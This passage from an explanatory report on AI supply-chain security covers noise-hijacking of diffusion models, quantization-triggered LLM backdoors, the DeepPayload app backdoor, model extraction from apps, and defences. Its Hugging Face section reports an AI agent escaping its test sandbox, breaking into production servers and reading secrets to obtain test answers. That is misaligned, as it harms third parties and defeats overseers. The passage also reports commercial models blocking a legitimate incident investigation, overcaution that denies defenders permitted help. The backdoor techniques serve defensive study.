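You, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionHijack*, changed what an image generator produced without touching its weights. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion starts with 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 random numbers. If the later steps add no further randomness, the picture x is fixed by those numbers z and the user's prompt c:

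x = f(z, c)

The random numbers the model uses to make a picture come from a generator in the software beneath it. An attacker who gets a malicious package onto the server can make the generator return a prepared set z\* every time. If the user then types the prompt c\* that the attacker planned for, the model produces the attacker's chosen picture, f(z\*, c\*). Some settings add fresh noise at each step, which the attacker can also control by fixing the generator's starting point.

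The researchers measured how similar the pictures were on a scale where 1 means identical, with 100 trials for each model.

| Model | Altered generator | Normal generator |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1.000 | 0.186 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.000 | 0.179 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 1.000 | 0.400 |

The attack is much weaker if the attacker can't predict the prompt. The similarity was then only 0.222 at the usual setting for how closely the model follows the prompt, compared with 0.109 for pictures made from truly random noise. In a test on version 1.5, 98% to 100% of the pictures got past the model's safety filter, partly because the attacker can try different noise in advance and keep the noise that produces pictures the filter accepts.

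The attack is undetectable only in tests of the model itself, though You et al. call it "inherently undetectable". The hash of the weights would match, a valid signature would stay valid, and a backdoor scanner would find nothing. Comparing the installed software with an approved copy could reveal the changed function or an extra package. Identical results from two requests for the same picture are also a strong hint of the attack, unless someone fixed the starting point on purpose.

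The researchers' defence is a hardware device that draws random numbers from a quantum process and passes them straight to the model. The device brought the similarity back to normal. But an attacker who can replace one function on a server can probably replace others, including the one that accepts the device's numbers. Checking the software is cheaper and also protects against attacks that don't involve randomness. This means approving and hashing the whole container image, and keeping the model's hash alongside.

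### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A company that downloads from a hub also depends on the hub's security. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. The agent got in through the software that processes uploaded datasets and used stolen credentials to spread.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent had been running on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned down. The models had apparently inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers and gone there to get them.

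Hugging Face at first reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, though it also read some records of searches. The agent ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

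Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had changed any public model, dataset or app, and it verified that its container images and published packages were clean. It closed the route the agent had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. The agent had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

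The absence of an unauthorised model release is reassuring, but as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out, it doesn't prove that the intruder had no way to make one. A company that had recorded a model's hashes before 9 July could compare them with the files on the hub afterwards. Without those records, it had to rely on Hugging Face's account.

The agent was looking for test answers. An intruder with the same access could have tampered with popular models and affected far more people.

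### Controls in order of effect

An internal registry of approved models comes first because every later step depends on it. Servers and training jobs load models only from the registry, and only the reviewers' account can add to it. This keeps out impostors such as the fake Qwen2 models, and the malicious packages needed to exploit the second and third vLLM flaws. The company can also keep working if a hub removes a model or goes offline.

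The registry should also hold software libraries, with exact versions for indirect dependencies. A waiting period for new releases is simple to add. OpenAI, for example, sets its package manager to refuse releases below a minimum age. Snyk wrote about Lightning 2.6.3 on the day it was released, so a delay of a few days would have kept that release out. The delay would also hold back urgent fixes like the one for vLLM, so teams need a quick way to approve those by hand.

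The second protection is isolated loading. The sandbox described earlier for pickle files suits any new package. It also makes sense for datasets and customer uploads, since the intruder at Hugging Face got in through a dataset and an attacker needed only a video to exploit the first vLLM flaw.

Third, each job should have permission to do only its own work. The retailer could divide the rights like this.

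| Job | May read | May write | May connect to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Nothing internal | A quarantine area | The hub |
| Review | The quarantine area | The registry | Nothing outside |
| Fine-tuning | One model and one set of messages | A holding area for new models | Nothing outside |
| Serving | One approved model | Its own log | The help-desk system |

Malicious code in the fine-tuning job could still copy customer messages into the new weights or spoil the model, but it couldn't replace the model in service or read the payment records. The reviewers would also examine the new model before moving it from the holding area to the registry. Having credentials expire after an hour further limits the damage. Without such limits, one break-in can expose a great deal. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents also got into the laboratory's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets,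 Axios reports.

Blocking outbound traffic is fourth because it helps only after malicious code is running. Most serving and training jobs don't need to contact the internet. If their access is blocked, a program like the one in the Lightning releases may collect passwords but can't send them out. Any exception weakens the block. OpenAI's test environment could reach the outside only through a proxy for installing packages, and the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in that proxy. Anything that still connects to the outside therefore needs prompt updates and close monitoring.

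Logs come last because they don't stop an attack, but they determine how quickly a company can respond to one. Each entry should identify the model by its hash as well as its name, because the honeypot's visitors tried to reuse official names. An entry for a refund might contain the following.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:32 |
| Hashes of the weights and any adapter | e4a0…5d; no adapter |
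| Hash of the chat template | 5b21…7e |
| Hash of the container image | c83f…11 |
| Request | Message 48,213 |
| Action | Refund of £18 |

The serving program should calculate the hashes from the files it loads rather than copy them from a settings file. If the retailer later learns that these weights contain a backdoor, it can use the log to list every refund the model issued with them. It can do the same if the fault was in the chat template or the serving software. The program must not be able to delete old log entries, because an intruder who took control of it could then delete them too. Since requests may contain personal details, the log can store a reference to each message, and the text can be kept somewhere with tighter access.

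Defenders also have to watch for signs of an attack. The security company Elastic recommends basing alerts on what a process does, such as reading stored credentials or contacting an unusual address, rather than broadly trusting an AI agent and everything it starts. These alerts don't require the defender to know how the attacker got in.

Hugging Face used AI to analyze its logs and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a suitable model vetted and ready before an incident. The model should be stored where an intruder in the main systems can't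 alter it.

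## Protecting models on edge devices

The retailer's phone app contains an 8-bit copy of its message classifier, which runs on customers' phones instead of on the help-desk server. A model that runs on an edge device, such as a phone, camera or vehicle, works without a connection and keeps private data on the device. But anyone who owns the device also has access to the model. An attacker can install the app, copy the model and study it for as long as they like.

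The company also has less control over a phone than over a server. *A Comprehensive Survey of AI Security Threats in IoT and Edge Cloud* (Cherappa, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that edge devices may run several services without the isolation and monitoring of a cloud platform. Logs may never leave the device, and owners can put off updates for months. The model may also differ from the one the company tested, because developers compress models to fit the device's memory. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory of a military handheld at 6 to 8 gigabytes, while a language model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

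### The kill chain on a device

| Stage | On an edge device | In a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker copies the model and examines it offline | The attacker sends requests, which appear in logs |
| Weaponization | The attacker can try out inputs and changes on an exact copy | The attacker often has to guess which model is running |
| Delivery | An altered app, a model update, a converted file or brief access to the device | A model package or software library |
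| Exploitation | A camera, microphone or message supplies the trigger | A request or document supplies it |
| Installation | The altered model stays until the device restores or updates it | Engineers can replace the model everywhere at once |
| Command and control | Often none, and the device may be offline | Often none, but the company can block and record traffic |
| Actions on objectives | A wrong warning to a driver, or a door that opens for a stranger | Stolen records, money or computing power |

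An attacker usually gains more from studying the model on their own phone than from altering it. Altering it usually harms nobody else, but every phone with the same version of the app has the same weights, so an input that fools one copy should fool them all. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* on a text-message filter that Apple ships for Indian English. Inserting invisible characters changed the filter's label for 13 of 20 messages. The iPhone and iPad copies were identical and gave identical results. This was an ordinary weakness, not a backdoor, but someone could search for a backdoor's trigger in the same way.

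Researchers have also used the kill chain to plan the defence of mobile networks. A base station with many antennas aims its signal at each phone, and a model can predict the right settings from pilots, which are short test signals sent by the phone. In *The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models using Defensive Distillation*, Kuzlu, Catak and colleagues (2022) advise network operators to start with a table of what an attacker could do at each stage of the kill chain. Their own table for future 6G networks combines the stages into three groups.

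| Group | Stages of the kill chain | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance, weaponization | Collects details of the base station's model and designs misleading noise |
| 2 | Delivery | Builds a copy of the model, finds its weaknesses and prepares false pilot signals |
| 3 | Exploitation and later stages | Sends the signals, causes wrong predictions and takes control through a backdoor |

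Kuzlu and colleagues tested only part of this chain. In simulations, they added four kinds of misleading noise to the inputs and measured how much the predictions changed. In the outdoor simulation, one kind gave a mean squared error of 0.0121 at the highest noise level in their comparison of defences. Training a second model on the first one's outputs before deployment reduced the error to 0.0060. They didn't test a backdoor, and false pilot signals alone wouldn't install one in a model whose weights are fixed. An operator filling in such a table should therefore mark which entries somebody has demonstrated, as MITRE does in its ATLAS catalogue.

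### Copying models out of apps

An Android app is a compressed folder, so anyone can unpack it and look for a model. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, searched 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese stores this way. They found 1,468 apps that ran models on the phone, and 602 (41%) left the model unprotected.

To tell whether a model file was encrypted, they measured its entropy, which shows how evenly the file uses the 256 possible values of a byte:

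H = −(p₀ log₂ p₀ + p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₂₅₅ log₂ p₂₅₅)

where each p is the share of bytes with that value. Encrypted data look random and score almost 8, the maximum. Most unencrypted models scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers counted a file as encrypted above 7.99, after ruling out compressed files, which can also score high.

Encryption often failed to keep models secret. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so Sun and colleagues ran apps with encrypted models and searched the phone's memory. They extracted models from 66% of these apps with fairly simple tools. Many app developers buy the same face-recognition or card-reading model from a specialist company, so the 18 different models recovered affected 347 apps.

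Later researchers automated more of the work. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a project that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites DeMistify, a tool that was tested on app models and could run 82.73% of them outside their apps. An attacker can sometimes skip the extraction, because many app developers start from public models. *NeuroDeX* also cites work by Huang and colleagues, who compared models in Android apps with those on TensorFlow Hub, a public collection, to help design attacks. If a match is close enough, the attacker can prepare the attack on the public model. There is no reliable figure for how many app models are derived from public ones.

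Many of Apple's own models are also easy to read. Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files from Apple devices and system software, and found 368 with unencrypted weights. For some of the 368, the only evidence was that a sample of the file looked like ordinary numbers. They also converted 155 of Apple's compiled models into a form that runs on standard software, which shows that compiling a model doesn't keep it hidden.

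Readable models help defenders too. An outside researcher can check a model on a phone for backdoors or compare it with the pretrained model it supposedly came from, but can't do this when the model stays on a company's server. Encryption makes models harder to examine for honest researchers as well as attackers.

### Adding a backdoor to a finished app

Most of the backdoors described so far required training or changes to the weights. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, showed that an attacker could add one to a model already packed in an app without doing either. They attached a small network that looks for a trigger object in each picture, and a switch that chooses between two answers:

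output = m × attacker's answer + (1 − m) × model's own answer

where m is 1 if the small network sees the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The original weights remain as they were, so comparing them with a clean copy would reveal nothing. Comparing the structure of the two networks would reveal the extra branch, which makes this backdoor easier to find than one trained into the weights.

The 93.5% success rate in the abstract is the accuracy of the small network that detects the trigger, measured on photographs with and without it. Among photographs that contained the trigger, the network recognised 89.3% when it was a warning icon, 73.2% when it was a face mask and 58.1% when it was a handwritten sign. Adding the backdoor to five well-known image classifiers slowed them by less than two milliseconds and lowered their accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

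Li and colleagues then searched 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained a suitable kind of model file. They put backdoored models into 54 of these apps without making them crash. These included payment and banking apps, a traffic-sign detector and an app that checks whether patients have taken their medicine. In one demonstration, an app that reads banknotes aloud for blind people mistook a marked 20-euro note for 500 Hungarian forints. None of the antivirus programs on the website VirusTotal flagged the altered apps.

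| Result | Apps |
|---|---|
| The app worked with the backdoored model | 54 |
| The app resisted repackaging | 34 |
| The researchers' tool could not read the model | 18 |
| The model did not take colour pictures | 8 |
| The model used an incompatible number format | 2 |

Only the checks against repackaging, which stop an app from working if its signature isn't the developer's, were a real defence. An attacker with a better tool could probably overcome the other obstacles. An attacker could alter 54 of the apps, but that number doesn't measure how many users were at risk. A victim would still have to install the altered app, perhaps from an unofficial store, or the attacker would have to replace the model another way, for instance while the app downloads it.

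*MalModel* (2024) describes a way to hide ordinary malware in the weights of a mobile model and run it only when a trigger appears. Weights are only numbers, so other code has to extract the malware and start it, which means the app's code needs checking as well as its model.

### Conversion as a step in the supply chain

Developers usually convert a model before putting it on a device. They may change its file format, remove parts of the network or quantize it. Smith and Ingram warn that moving between formats, for example from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite, can introduce errors or let someone alter the model. Conversion can be dangerous even when everyone involved is honest.

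Quantization rounds each weight w to a multiple of some step s:

ŵ = s × round(w / s)

Quantizing with a step of 0.1 rounds a weight of 0.26 to 0.3. Suppose part of a network adds up 100 such weights and the model misbehaves if the total is above 28. At full precision the total is 26 and the model behaves well, but quantization raises the total to 30 and the model misbehaves. An attacker can therefore publish a full-precision model that passes tests but becomes harmful when a user quantizes it. The user sets off the backdoor without typing any trigger.

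Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) were the first to show this on language models, in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. They altered a coding model, StarCoder 3B, so that it wrote secure code more often than the original at full precision but almost never after conversion to 8-bit. They tested for four kinds of security flaw in Python programs.

That attack worked on simple conversions that users can quickly do themselves. The most popular GGUF formats choose their rounding steps by a longer search, but Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that this doesn't make them safer. The team altered three models and tested nine GGUF formats, from 2 to 6 bits per weight. The table includes some of their results.

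| Model and format | Behaviour measured | Original, full precision | Altered, full precision | Altered, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 3B, 8-bit (2024) | Writes secure code | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit GGUF (2025) | Writes secure code | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit GGUF (2025) | Mentions McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit GGUF (2025) | Refuses harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
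| Qwen2.5 3B, 4-bit GGUF (2025) | Gives in to jailbreaks | 6.0% | 8.0% | 93.7% |

General benchmarks would not have revealed the change. When the Llama model switched from writing secure code to writing insecure code, its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 65.7% to 64.6%, about the drop a user expects from quantization. The attacker also doesn't have to know which GGUF format people will choose, because a single altered model wrote insecure code in all nine, although the effect was usually weaker than when the researchers targeted one format.

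In this scenario, an innocent volunteer makes the GGUF file, so neither the volunteer's signature nor an exact rebuild would reveal the attack.

Dardini and colleagues tested the attack on two models that translate from English to Ukrainian. At full precision, neither model confused the terms for friendly and hostile forces in the test messages. After a 4-bit conversion, one reversed 82% of these terms and the other 85%. The messages were artificial, which may have made the attack easier. The altered models also lost some general translation quality, so a strict buyer might have rejected them.

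The result depended heavily on the type of conversion. Dardini and colleagues prepared one model, NLLB, for an 8-bit format, in which it reversed 84% of the terms. It still reversed 46% in one 4-bit format, but only 5% in two other 4-bit formats. A clean test of one 4-bit copy is therefore weak evidence that another is clean.

Quantization can also fail to remove an ordinary backdoor. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested image-and-text models that AI agents had backdoored by editing the weights. The backdoor in one content-moderation model worked every time after both 4-bit and 8-bit conversion. In other cases, quantization disabled the backdoor but also ruined the model's normal answers.

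Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them can disrupt an attack that depends on rounding. The right amount of noise differed by a factor of ten between two models, and too much made them worse. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes using only harmless inputs to repair the changes that quantization causes inside a model. The method is meant for defenders who don't know whether there has been an attack.

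The most dependable precaution is to test the converted file in the software that will run it. This is easier in one respect than looking for other backdoors, because the harmful behaviour needs no trigger in the input and should appear in ordinary use. The tester can give the same inputs to the full-size and converted models and investigate any large difference. The tests have to cover the behaviour that matters, such as code security or the meaning of critical words, as well as general ability. An attacker could also plant a backdoor that needs both quantization and a trigger, which these comparisons could miss.

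### Changing weights on the device

Someone with enough access to a device can alter its model after installation. Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in the 208-byte weights file of an Apple model that decides how to arrange suggestions. This changed the model's answer for seven of eight test inputs and left the eighth tied. The change had no trigger, so it was closer to sabotage than to a backdoor.

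They made this change on a simulated iPhone that they had jailbroken, which removes Apple's restrictions on what the user can do. They observed no check of the weights when the model loaded. On an ordinary iPhone, even an attacker with full control of the running software can't normally write to the part of the system that holds these files. The device verifies that part when it starts, and a restart restored the original predictions. The researchers also loaded the model themselves and didn't show that Apple's own software acted on the false answers.

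A fault in the memory chips can change a weight without changing the model file. Some bits affect a weight's value far more than others. In a common 16-bit format, flipping one bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. In an 8-bit integer format, flipping the sign bit turns 5 into −123. A flipped bit usually does less damage to a quantized model because an 8-bit weight has a limited range.

An attacker can cause such faults by reading rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip, a technique called Rowhammer. This is much harder than editing a file because the attacker has to run a program on the same device, the memory chips must be vulnerable, and an important weight has to be stored where a bit can flip. The attacker also needs to know which bits to change, which is easier with an extracted copy of the model. Someone with physical access to the device could instead disturb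 its power supply, but would find it difficult to target a particular bit.

Hashing the stored file can't detect a memory fault, because the file is still correct. Error-correcting memory repairs many single-bit flips, and most servers have it, but cheaper devices may not. A program can also reload the model or periodically recheck the weights in memory, though rechecking slows the device and uses battery power. Most attackers would find it much easier to use a malicious app or model, so memory faults are mainly a concern for devices where one wrong answer could injure someone.

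### What the controls cost

| Control | What it does | Main cost on a small device |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Stops altered system software from starting | Keys built into the hardware |
| Signed model updates | Reject models the maker didn't approve | Time to hash the file, and a full download for each new model |
| Encrypted weights | Prevent people from simply copying the file | Slower loading, and a key to protect |
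| Trusted hardware | Keeps the model apart from the rest of the device | Scarce protected memory |
| Remote attestation | Lets a server check what the device is running | A hardware key, a connection and a server |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier model | Storage for a second copy |

Secure boot protects only the files that the device verifies when it starts. Apple also delivers some models as separate downloads, which are outside the sealed system. These models need their own signatures, which the device should check each time it loads a model. Agyemang and colleagues argue that this would add little delay. At half a gigabyte per second, hashing the 1.4-megabyte message filter would take about three milliseconds, while Apple's message models took 21 to 384 milliseconds to load for the first time. Hashing a 4-gigabyte language model would take eight seconds, so its developers might prefer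 to have the device check each block as it reads the file.

The signature has to cover the converted file. Models that learn on the device are harder to sign because training changes the weights, so the original hash no longer matches. Eleven of the Apple files that Agyemang and colleagues examined allow such training. The training software would have to sign each new version with a key that other programs can't use.

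Encryption is least useful for a model with a public parent, as in the retailer's case, because an attacker can download most of what the encryption hides. It makes more sense for a company whose model is its main product. Such a company may also want trusted hardware, because the weights must be decrypted when the model runs. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes running language models in TrustZone, a protected area of Arm processors. One of its examples, an 8-bit model with 8 billion weights, takes up about 8 gigabytes, as much as the whole memory of some phones.

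In remote attestation, a server sends the device a random number. A protected chip signs that number together with hashes of the software and the model, and the server compares the hashes with its list of approved hashes. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old response. The result describes the device only at the moment of measurement, and a translation device used offline in the field can't complete the check.

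Rollback helps with a bad update but can also help an attacker, who might reinstall an old model with a known backdoor. A device can prevent this by storing a minimum version number that only the maker can raise. The maker shouldn't raise it until the new model has been shown to work reliably, or the device will have no earlier version to return to. Cherappa and colleagues recommend releasing updates in stages. With a 4-gigabyte model and a million phones, starting with 1% of them also means discovering a fault after sending 40 terabytes instead of 4,000.

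The retailer's classifier is small, so signing the converted file and checking it at every load would take almost no time. None of these controls makes a customer's phone as trustworthy as the company's own server, because the owner may have altered the app. The phone can sort a message to save time, but the server should do its own check before issuing a refund.
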